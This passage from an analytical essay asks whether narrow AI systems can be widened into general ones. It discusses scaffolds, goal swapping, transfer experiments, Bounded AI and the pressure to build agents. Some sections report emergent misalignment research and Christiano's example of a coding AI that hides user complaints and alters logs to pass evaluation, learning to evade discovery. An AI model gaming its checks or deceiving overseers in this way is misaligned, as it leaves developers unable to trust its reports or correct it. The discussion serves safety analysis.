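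This would be true of the list even if nobody acted on it. A reader would have to recognize the harmful plans, and might have to reject a great many before reaching a good one. So if Wentworth is right, a powerful planner with broad knowledge is already dangerous when it only writes, and the safeguard that the scaffold removes was weaker than it looked.

Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and he asked what makes curing cancer so different. Scope explains at least the chess case, because a chess program can evaluate only chess moves and would still only play chess if given a scaffold. Curing cancer can involve almost anything in the world, unless people first divide it into smaller problems.

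People have a strong practical reason to add the loop for research, because no written plan can cover everything that might happen. If each experiment has ten possible results, a plan for ten experiments has to allow for 10 billion sequences of results. Someone has to keep deciding what to do next, and a scaffold lets the system do it.

A scaffold mainly adds autonomy, and it may even make a system more specialized. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that developers usually build domain knowledge into a scaffold, which can make the system worse at other tasks. But a scaffold can also give a system new information by connecting it to a search engine or a laboratory. How much the system could do with that information depends on what it can already understand, and a protein predictor, for example, can't read a web page.

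### Swapping the goal

*Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a goal-complete AI as one that can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. The argument for goal-completeness predicts that changing an AI's purpose will become as easy as changing a computer's software.

The name refers to Turing-completeness, the ability of a general-purpose computer to run any computation. In the 1970s, engineers designed circuits specifically for the video game Breakout. Later games ran as software on general-purpose processors, which are now common in microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes. The post's author expects AI to follow the same path, until systems consist of a general engine for achieving goals and a separate description of the goal. Someone could then make a drug-design AI pursue almost any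 other goal by editing the goal description.

The analogy with Turing-completeness is weaker than it sounds, because Turing-completeness has an exact definition and a proof that one machine can imitate all the others, while there is no comparable proof about goals. A commenter cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no optimization method beats random choice when averaged over all possible goals, and noted that people care about only a tiny subset of these goals. The author replied that the same objection would apply to Turing-completeness, since most theoretically possible computations have enormous, nearly random outputs that no real computer could produce. The commenter also pointed out that a program acting at random would eventually achieve any goal, so the definition depends heavily on the word "effectively". The author agreed that very slow or weak steering was a degenerate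 case.

Another commenter, an engineer who had worked on everything from microcontrollers to AI chips, expected developers to avoid goal-complete AI. The engineer's teams could have put a $5 Linux computer in their products, but where possible they used a microcontroller, which was simpler, more reliable and $3 cheaper. Similarly, the engineer expected developers to distill general AI models into smaller ones, restrict their inputs and freeze their weights. The author thought goal-complete AI would perform so well that people would use it anyway.

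Whether someone can change the goal of an existing narrow system depends on how the system represents that goal. AlphaZero's goal is partly in the simulator, which scores finished games, and partly in the network, which estimates the likely result of unfinished ones. If a programmer made stalemate a win in the simulator but kept the old network, AlphaZero's search would count a stalemate a few moves away as a win. It would still undervalue positions that led to stalemate much later, because the network was trained under the old rules.

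MuZero's goal could be harder to change. Its internal model only has to predict rewards, promising moves and likely results, not reconstruct the screen. If the color of a wall never affects the score, training does not reward the model for tracking it, so a new goal that depended on the color would require more training. Agents that can already achieve many goals are easier to redirect, since the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that their choices contain a usable model of their environment. Designers who want a system's goal to be hard to change therefore have a reason to train it for only one.

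A system can also accept a huge range of goals and remain narrow. Every formal statement given to AlphaProof is a new goal, but its only actions are steps in a proof. Changing a system's goal is more worrying as a form of misuse than as a way to make the system general. If a program designs medicines by rewarding effectiveness and penalizing toxicity, someone might get it to design poisons by reversing the penalty, which would make the program much more dangerous but no more general.

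### Building new systems from narrow ones

Drexler's 2019 report describes a world in which "comprehensive AI services" do everything people might want from AGI. Each service performs a task for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so general AI can be "an open-ended service able to provide new AI services by developing new capabilities".

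Suppose a hospital wants a system that can read a new kind of scan. One service might find out what the doctors need, others could gather data and train a network, and another could try to make the network fail. The hospital would receive a finished program that no longer learns. If the scanner changed, the development services would build a new version. No service would have to modify itself or do everything.

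The set of services would not be narrow, because it could extend itself to whatever domain somebody asked for. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his model is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI. He claims that the advantage is control, because developers could limit each service's size, what information it receives and what it remembers, and could set services to check one another.

It is less clear that the individual services would be narrow. Drexler wants to limit each service's task, but he thinks the service can safely have broad knowledge of the world. A translator of this kind would do only one job, but it could know an enormous amount. His list of likely services also includes models that predict human approval, the kind of model Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

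The services that develop other services pose a bigger problem, because they have to handle whatever request comes next. To turn any request into a specification and choose suitable training data, they would need some understanding of every domain. Ten services sharing the work would still need that understanding between them. Human developers now provide much of it. If AI took over their part, the services themselves would need general problem-solving ability. Hubinger's sandboxed system that builds other models has the same problem within a single system.

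Connecting finished narrow systems without such a developer achieves much less. A Go program connected to a protein predictor can play Go and predict proteins, but it can't write a letter.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less general agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract figures from them, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a financial report that none of the four could have produced alone. They think such a network could become general gradually, or suddenly if someone added a better coordinator, and that people might not notice right away.

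Adding a coordinator could require only a small change in code but have very large effects. But the agents in the example have to understand requests, documents and each other's results, which language models with different tools can do and AlphaFold and AlphaZero can't. The example is therefore better evidence about combining fairly general systems with different skills than about combining narrow ones.

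Developers have also changed how they make specialized services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the 2019 report for giving the impression that they would train a model from scratch for each task, and for neglecting foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A service built on a foundation model may do a single job but contain knowledge about much of the world. Someone who gave it another job would be using knowledge the model already had.

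In 2019, Drexler wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. In a later update, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he thought his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He added that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. He hoped the services would also help people control such agents.

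### Which systems each route affects

| System | New data | Scaffold | New goal | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor, such as AlphaFold | Expensive unless its skills transfer | Produces more predictions | Little effect, since it doesn't choose actions | Contributes one skill |
| Game player, such as AlphaZero | DeepMind trained a new network for each game | Plays more games | Easy to edit, but the network needs retraining | Contributes one skill |
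| Theorem prover trained on text and code, such as AlphaProof | Possibly cheap, because its training was broader | Works on longer mathematical projects | Already accepts any formal statement | Could check or help design other programs |
| Planner that models most of the physical world | Possibly cheap, if only a few subjects are missing | Can become an agent immediately | Cheap if the goal is separate from the world model | Could design other systems |
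| Language model that a company uses for one task | Often unnecessary | Can become an agent immediately | May take only a new prompt | Could coordinate other systems |

The last two rows fit premise 3 best, but those systems already have a broad scope. AlphaFold and AlphaZero fit it worst, because an easily built scaffold or a new goal would still leave them inside their domains.

The hardest case is a system that learns to plan its own experiments in a single science. A programmer could use a simple scaffold to let it run those experiments, and could perhaps give it a new goal within the same science just as easily. Making it competent in other subjects would take new data, and the effort required would depend on how much of its skill at planning experiments was general planning skill.

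## What experiments show about generality from narrow training

Researchers can test how much of a skill is general by training a network in one domain and testing it in another. The cleanest tests start from random weights, so anything that carries over must come from the narrow training or the network's design. Giving a language model extra training in one domain is a poorer test, because its earlier training included text about most of the others.

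### Rules learned from DNA

Language models can pick up a rule from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model that reads "cat, tac" and "dog, god" may reverse the next word too. Nearly all the early evidence came from models trained on human text, so the ability might have depended on something peculiar to language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for in-context learning in Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence.

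Researchers tested Evo2, a model trained on DNA, on 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or swapping every 0 and 1. In each trial, they chose two of DNA's four letters at random to stand for 0 and 1, gave the model up to 128 worked examples, and asked it to complete a new one. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo2 were right more than 40% of the time. Always guessing the most common output in the examples was less accurate, and its accuracy didn't improve with more examples.

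Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a similar amount of computation, scored nearly 35% on the same rules written in arbitrary digits. The comparison probably favors Evo2, because long strings of a few repeated letters look like DNA, while very little human text consists of long strings of repeated digits. In this format, Qwen3 copied a string unchanged in only one trial out of eight, though it copies strings easily when the examples look more familiar. Breslow and colleagues treat the result as proof that a DNA model can learn in context, not that it does so better than a language model.

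A follow-up, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested the rules on models trained on other kinds of data. As a control, the researchers shuffled the outputs among the examples, so the prompt contained the same strings in the wrong pairs. A model that only imitates the outputs should score about the same with or without the shuffling.

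| What the model learned from | Examples in the prompt | Score with correct pairs | Score with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 64 | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| DNA | 64 | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Integer sequences | 64 | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 31 | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Time series | 48 | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | 48 | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| Piano music | 32 | 17.3% | 16.2% |

(The shuffled scores are well above zero partly because some rules always give the same output.)

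Apart from the image model, the models in the first six rows tended to benefit from correct pairs on the same rules as each other, so they may use similar methods. The integer model had an advantage because it learned from an encyclopedia of number sequences that contains many such puzzles.

A chess model did no better with correct pairs than with shuffled ones. The researchers had to encode four-digit strings as knight moves and could fit only eight examples. The chess and music models also had only about 50 million parameters each, while the models in the first six rows had 200 million to 40 billion. Breslow and colleagues call such failures weak evidence, because a different encoding might have worked.

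These results give some support to Yudkowsky's view that training tends to find general patterns. Nobody trained the protein model to infer rules from examples, and the rules it inferred had nothing to do with proteins. But it got about three-quarters of the answers wrong, and somebody had to translate the problem into amino acids first. The ability also adds no facts about the world, so a DNA model that can reverse a string doesn't necessarily contain any information about people.

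The ability also did not always increase with model size. The advantage from correct pairs was largest in the Evo2 model with 7 billion parameters, not the one with 40 billion. Among the protein models, it peaked at 764 million parameters, although the largest had 6.4 billion.

### Abstract patterns before text

Cellular automata are a very narrow domain. Each is a row or grid of cells that all change together, with each cell following a simple rule about its neighbours. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained many networks of GPT-2's design from scratch, each on a different automaton. They then froze all but the input and output layers and retrained those layers on puzzles about changing shapes and on predicting the moves of strong chess players. The earlier experiment with GPT-2 went the other way, from text to narrow tasks.

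Networks that had learned more complex automata generally mastered the puzzles in fewer passes through the data and predicted chess moves more accurately. Very simple automata and some of the most chaotic ones helped less. Most of the networks eventually got nearly everything right on the puzzles, so the benefit there was faster learning.

Other researchers have used abstract patterns as a short warm-up before ordinary training on text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated grids that each followed a different, randomly chosen rule, which the model had to work out from the grid's history. Models with up to 3 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of these grids went on to reach a perplexity on ordinary text up to about 6% lower than models without the warm-up. The grids even worked better than a warm-up on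 1.6 billion tokens of text. The gain on school mathematics problems was small, from 36.6% to 37.9% solved with 32 attempts at each.

Lee and colleagues also reset different parts of the network after the warm-up to find out which ones mattered. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier parts of a sequence. On web text, keeping some of the other layers hurt performance, apparently because they had stored statistics about the grids.

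Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, had earlier warmed models up on formal languages, such as strings of nested brackets, and argued that this taught them something like grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, a warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten general tests by 1.3 points, while the same number of extra training steps on ordinary text raised it by 0.2. The models didn't reliably get better at judging grammar, but they did get better at finding and repeating something from much earlier in a passage, which matching brackets also requires.

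So the training may have transferred little more than practice at looking back. Another exercise, deleting repeated symbols from a list, lowered the average by 7.2 points. When the later training contained only code and mathematics, with no web text, the benefit of training on brackets shrank to 0.2 points.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used almost no natural data. One network writes short programs, and a second network learns to predict their output. The researchers reward the first network for programs that push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. As they spent more computation, the second network steadily got better at predicting text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution produced much slower progress. The researchers chose some settings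 by checking predictions of web text and DNA, so a little information about the world got in. An earlier paper, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), found a similar effect with randomly generated data.

This isn't narrow training, because the programs could in principle describe any pattern a computer can produce. But it shows a limit to what davidad's octopus test can guarantee, since a network whose inputs reveal nothing about our world can still get better at learning about whatever world it is later shown. Cowsik and colleagues similarly distinguish general structure from "contingent information", the facts about a particular world, which self-play can't supply. All their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows how the effect changes in larger ones.

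These studies also allow a rough estimate of how much narrow or abstract training reduces the cost of learning something else:

| Earlier training | Later training | Later data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Formal languages (Hu and colleagues) | Text | 33% |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | Text, mathematics or code | 23–38% |
| Nested brackets (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Mostly web text | About 25% |
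| Self-written programs (Cowsik and colleagues) | Images | 28% |
| Self-written programs (Cowsik and colleagues) | Sound recordings | 35% |

The second row converts a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times into a saving, counting the warm-up itself. The last two rows leave out the compute used for self-play. In the invented compute example for adding a domain to a protein model, these savings would fall between the case where transfer saved half the new training and the case where it saved nothing, far below 99%. A trillion tokens of protein data might help more than a short warm-up, or less, since these researchers chose patterns they expected to help.

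### Skill without the underlying law

Some networks become extremely good at a task without learning anything they can use on a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which can be calculated with Newton's law from two masses and the distance between them.

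The predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to describe them and got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula did not include distance and took the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this test seems unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit reveals very little about that mass, since heavy and light planets follow nearly the same orbit around a sun. This objection is weaker for a separate test on our own solar system, where the model was trained on 1% of the true forces and still predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer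 failed.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, using new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the discs. A transformer trained on millions of games gave the same answer for the same board no more consistently than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). It was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). The earlier probing experiments had found a representation of the board inside such networks, so a network can contain this information without relying on it to learn a new task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to draw the whole board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves, which were all the original training had required.

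Chess networks generalize within chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very different from those in its training data. It kept choosing legal moves, and it found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. They also tested it on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but not on anything outside the chess family.

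AlphaZero is the usual example of superhuman skill that stayed narrow, but its Go network could hardly have shown any ability outside Go. It accepts only Go positions and outputs only Go moves and an estimate of who is winning. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results don't show whether the Go network's middle layers would have helped with chess.

### Narrow training for general models

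Results that sound more dramatic come from models that were already general before the experiment. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, got better at mathematics after reinforcement learning on simple visual games, with no mathematics in that training. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that training the language model Qwen3-8B on chess improved its performance on a mathematics competition and a set of logic puzzles.

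Other studies have found much less generalization. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely improved performance on programming or science questions and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both. On average, first-attempt accuracy rose by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but fell by 0.27% on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

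How well narrow training generalizes seems to depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers it is given, while in reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts and training favours those that score well. Chu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorize its examples, while reinforcement learning generalizes better to unfamiliar cases. ChessArena fits this pattern, since most of its gains came from reinforcement learning, and supervised training on chess sometimes hurt performance on code.

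Such gains can overstate transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after supervised training, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the original model scored low largely because it didn't put its answers in the expected format. The rise from 55% to 65% is better evidence of transfer, though only within mathematics.

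None of these studies can show that a narrow system becomes general, because the models had already learned from text or images on a huge range of subjects. A model that improves at mathematics after playing chess may have learned to check its work, but it already knew the mathematics. A control would need a network trained only on chess, which couldn't read the mathematics questions.

There is some direct evidence that the training brings out existing abilities. In *Breaking Barriers*, models trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved in accuracy by 21.40% on mathematics and 12.16% on code, more than in the domain they were trained on. They are unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from those questions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in one domain mainly helped with others that the original model's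 training had covered heavily, such as mathematics, code and science. Subjects with less coverage were hard to improve without training on them directly.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Narrow training can also change a general model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes that users hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

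*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that in the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The models seem to have responded to what the code implied about whoever was writing it, which they could do only because they had already learned a lot about people and their motives.

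Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Follow the Gradient* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that different harmful fine-tunings lead to a shared internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that training settles on this broad change because it is more stable than one limited to code and had more influence during the original training on text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. It investigates this by comparing three versions of a Qwen coding model: one before safety training, one after it, and one further trained on insecure code.

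On either account, the broad effect depends on something the model already had before it was trained on insecure code. Training Mini-Enedina, the small model of rotating shafts, on unsafe shaft designs might have made it produce more unsafe designs, but it had no behavior on other subjects for the training to corrupt. A company that fine-tunes a general model into a "narrow" product risks changing how the model behaves far outside the product's domain.

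### How the results bear on the premises

The networks trained from scratch provide only indirect evidence about premise 1, that hard problems require general problem-solving machinery. The DNA and protein models show that such machinery can develop even when no one trains for it. The orbit model shows that a network can solve the problem it was trained on almost perfectly without learning the law that would have helped with the next problem. But all these tasks came with abundant solved examples, so none was hard in the sense that matters most for the premise. The experiments on general models provide no evidence about premise 1, because they can't show what a narrow system would have needed.

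The same from-scratch experiments partly support premise 2, that data, inputs or goals keep a system narrow. In Lee and colleagues' networks, the attention layers were useful on new kinds of data, while other layers were specific to the grids. The premise looks wrong for the orbit and Othello networks, which had little to build on when given new data and a new goal.

Premise 3, that the change takes few resources, looks weak for systems built from scratch if savings of a quarter to two-fifths are typical. It is much stronger for products made from language models, where modest further training can bring out abilities in several domains at once.

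The evidence still lacks a transfer test on a narrow system that is superhuman at something difficult. Researchers could take AlphaZero's Go network, replace its input and output layers, and measure how much training it needs to reach a fixed standard at chess, then at something less similar, such as predicting proteins. They would compare it with a network of the same size that starts from random weights, and with copies of the Go network saved earlier in its training, when it played badly. If the network needed less and less training on the new tasks as it got better at Go, very capable narrow systems would be closer to general ones than weak ones are. If this benefit levelled off early, that would suggest developers can push skill in one domain a long way without making the system much more general. The same comparison on a system that plans its own experiments would be even more informative,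 because Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed most about such systems.

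## Whether narrow systems are useful enough, and the pressure to widen them

Premise 4, that someone or the system itself will widen a narrow system, is mostly a claim about incentives. If narrow systems could do nearly everything people want from AI, few developers would pay to widen them, and a rule against widening might hold. If they fall well short, developers can make money by widening them. The premise should also be slightly broader, because a competitor could instead build a general system that does the same job, and customers could switch to it.

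### Bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Bullock (2025) ask what options remain if nobody slows AI down or works out how to align it in time. They propose systems that can have large effects, but only in a chosen domain and within set constraints. They picture a space with one dimension for each capability, and conjecture that it contains a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", where systems are capable enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence but not to do harm that nobody can limit or interrupt. They give reasons to hope that this zone exists, but no proof, and leave the question open.

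A designer specifies a Bounded AI by answering two questions, how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them, once for the domain and once for the world outside it. One of their examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or organoids, small pieces of tissue grown to resemble an organ. Its specification might look like this:

| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them? |
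|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Damaged equipment or a dangerous compound | Yes, if a person or a simple program checks each experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | A drug that harms patients years later, or whatever the assistant can do online | Clinical trials catch many bad drugs, but an action online may be over before anyone notices |

The assistant counts as Bounded AI if people can conclude from these answers that using it won't do unacceptable damage. The larger or less certain its possible effects, the surer people must be that they can stop those effects.

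Bagiński and Bullock would not let this assistant have a good model of human psychology or the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere, but they also want it to read the research literature and search the internet. Medical journals cover psychiatry and how to persuade patients to take their pills, and the internet covers most other subjects. Leaving psychology out of the training data wouldn't be enough, because O'Brien's filtered models could use facts they had never learned when those facts were in the prompt. Even with a narrow job and narrow permissions, the assistant might not have a much smaller scope than a chatbot.

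Many of the most valuable domains are what Bagiński and Bullock call high-risk, meaning that the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Their examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software that lives depend on. The benefits in these domains tempt developers to build a capable system and to be too optimistic about its safety. Bagiński and Bullock also rule out automating alignment research as a whole, because nobody understands it well enough to set bounds for the system, though a system might take on subtasks that people can check. The Goldilocks Zone could therefore be smallest in the domains where people most want help.

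They leave open the separate question of whether a system would stay in the zone. It might leave because it kept learning or modified itself, because people modified it, or because its surroundings changed. Some of their evidence that a system can have one capability without another is now dated. In early 2025 they could point out that OpenAI's o1 answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. That was an accidental gap in a general model, and developers have good reason to fill such gaps. Their other example, AlphaFold, is stronger because its training data left out information about people, and adding that information would not improve its predictions.

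### The case that narrow is enough

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He adds that if some benefits do require superhuman general systems, people can decide to build those later and more carefully. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, quoted by Bagiński and Bullock, Max Tegmark supports going "full steam ahead" with tool AI and allowing every tool that meets national safety standards.

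These claims are weaker than they sound. "Tool AI" in this sense includes a highly capable general adviser that never acts on its own, so Aguirre could be right about tools even if narrow systems achieved little. His fallback also assumes that people would wait for the remaining benefits. Someone with an untreatable disease might find waiting unreasonable, as might a government that expected a rival to go ahead.

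*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a more practical case, based on policing. A program that decides whether two photographs show the same face is either right or wrong. Its developers can measure how often it errs and whether it errs more for one ethnic group than another, and other police forces can learn something about the same task from one force's findings. When a general model summarizes a witness statement, there is no single correct answer, and the summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

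Relins and Birks recommend "technological parsimony", which means preferring a narrow tool wherever one will do. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until there is adequate evidence about them. They don't think narrowness guarantees safety, and they cite well-known failures of narrow systems in criminal justice. They are concerned with accuracy and fairness and don't mention an AI escaping control, but those concerns give organizations that have to defend their mistakes in court a reason to choose narrow systems.

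Relins and Birks's argument also shows why general models are tempting. Narrow tools are hard to build because they require good labelled data and specialist engineers. They count this difficulty as a benefit, because it keeps the number of tools small enough for regulators to inspect. With a general model, each new application takes about as much work as writing a prompt, which a police force short of money will probably see as an advantage.

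### Why competition favours wider systems

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why people will choose agents over tools. The economic reason is that human review, though a safeguard, is slow, and it delays the work proportionally more as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes five days to design an experiment and a person takes another five to check it. Without the person, the laboratory would work twice as fast. If a new version of the AI does its part a hundred times faster, the cycle takes 5.05 days with the person and little more than an hour without, so removing the person makes the laboratory 101 times faster.

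The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting often does help, because a system that picks its own experiments can stop early when the answer is clear and put the effort into questions where its answers are least certain.

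Most of Branwen's argument concerns autonomy. AlphaZero plays without a human reviewing its moves, but its Go network still models only Go. A narrow system can therefore provide the speed Branwen describes without becoming general. His argument about learning is more relevant to scope, because he counts searching large databases and the internet among the actions that make a system more intelligent. A drug-design system that retrieved whatever data improved its results would gradually take in information about the wider world that its designers had left out.

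One could adapt his comparison to breadth. A general model doesn't have to use its information about cooking when it designs a protein, so the best general model should be at least as good at proteins as the best narrow one. But this argument leaves out the cost of training and running the general model, which has to be large enough to hold the cooking information as well.

Another part of the premise is that the system might widen itself. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if a tool has to find the best plan using its owner's resources, the tool is one of those resources and may be cleverer than all the others, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. To find this plan, the tool has to represent itself as something that could act. A planner with broad knowledge could do that, but a protein predictor outputs coordinates, which can't express a plan to put it in charge.

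So the narrowest systems would become more general only if people made them so. According to Bagiński and Bullock, the biggest laboratories are pursuing general superintelligence instead of narrow systems because they see it as the best way to get the benefits of superintelligence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains the related push towards agents by saying that agents make business sense and users want them.

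Paul Christiano, who had dismissed the behaviorist genie, is more sympathetic to systems that are narrow in a different way, pursuing limited, short-term goals however much they know. He thinks a deliberate focus on such systems could significantly, but not indefinitely, postpone the point at which alignment problems become fatal, partly because checking work is often easier than doing it.

Christiano's example is an AI that writes a company's software. The company can judge the code by reading it or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running it is often more informative, so competition pushes companies that way, but judging code by those reports also rewards code that hides complaints or alters logs. Suppose the company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to leave the logs alone, or to alter them only in ways the company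 won't discover. In the second case, the company has given long-term aims to a system it wanted only for short tasks. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

One reply was that a company suffers when its own AI fakes the logs, so it has a strong reason to stop it, unlike a factory whose smoke pollutes someone else's town. That seems right for tampering the company notices. It is harder when retraining makes the visible problem go away, because the company can easily mistake this for a solution.

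Christiano defines narrowness by a system's goals, but his story depends on broad scope, because the AI can interfere with complaints by drawing on its understanding of servers and users. An AI with goals limited to an hour could still do this, but limiting what it knows would prevent much of the interference.

### General and specialised models for proteins

Protein research is a good test of whether general models will replace narrow ones, because specialised systems have long been strong there. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI had earlier built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*.

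GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to each target. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for these shapes and helped choose which ones to test. A company called Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them attached to their targets. According to a summary by the Japanese site oaoage (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, and one was for the hardest target.

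| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attached to their target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Designing a protein around a required piece of structure, on a computer benchmark | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a required overall fold | 18.9% (OpenAI) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
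| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory comparison in the first row comes from the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) and is loose, because the two experiments differed in more than the model. Ifeng also reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the benchmark in the second row, so the leading model there is one that nobody outside OpenAI can use. OpenAI warns that models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks.

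RFdiffusion is also an old baseline. RFdiffusion3 has succeeded it, and the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA's *RFD4-Proteina* is a newer specialised design model. Beating the original RFdiffusion shows only that general models have caught up with earlier specialised models.

Specialised systems still lead at predicting whole protein structures, which is AlphaFold's task. According to oaoage, OpenAI's models remain weak at it. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang, 2026) describes a benchmark on which general models beat the best automated methods from the early rounds of CASP, a structure prediction contest, but those methods were much weaker than AlphaFold. Ouyang also tested whether Mythos 5.1, a general Anthropic model, could fold proteins as a human expert would, and concluded that such models depend on recalling proteins they have seen.

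A general model can outperform specialised ones if its developer trains it on their data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, showed 22 language models the beginnings of 668 proteins that almost nobody has written about and asked for the next amino acid. Tu then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled, to see how much of a model's accuracy came from their order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones, a gap of 45 points. The best open protein language model that Tu ran, ProGen3-3B, had a gap of 32.5 points. The latest Claude models could also predict proteins first published after the models' training ended, so they had not just memorised known sequences.

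None of the GPT or Gemini models had a gap of more than 3 points. These models are about as general as Claude, so breadth alone did not produce this skill. Tu found that the latest Claude models did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do, and concluded that Anthropic had trained them on protein sequences in bulk. This supports the view that skill at proteins comes from data about proteins, which a narrow system can also have. But it also means that a developer can add a narrow system's skill to a general model by buying or downloading the data.

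### What the alternatives cost

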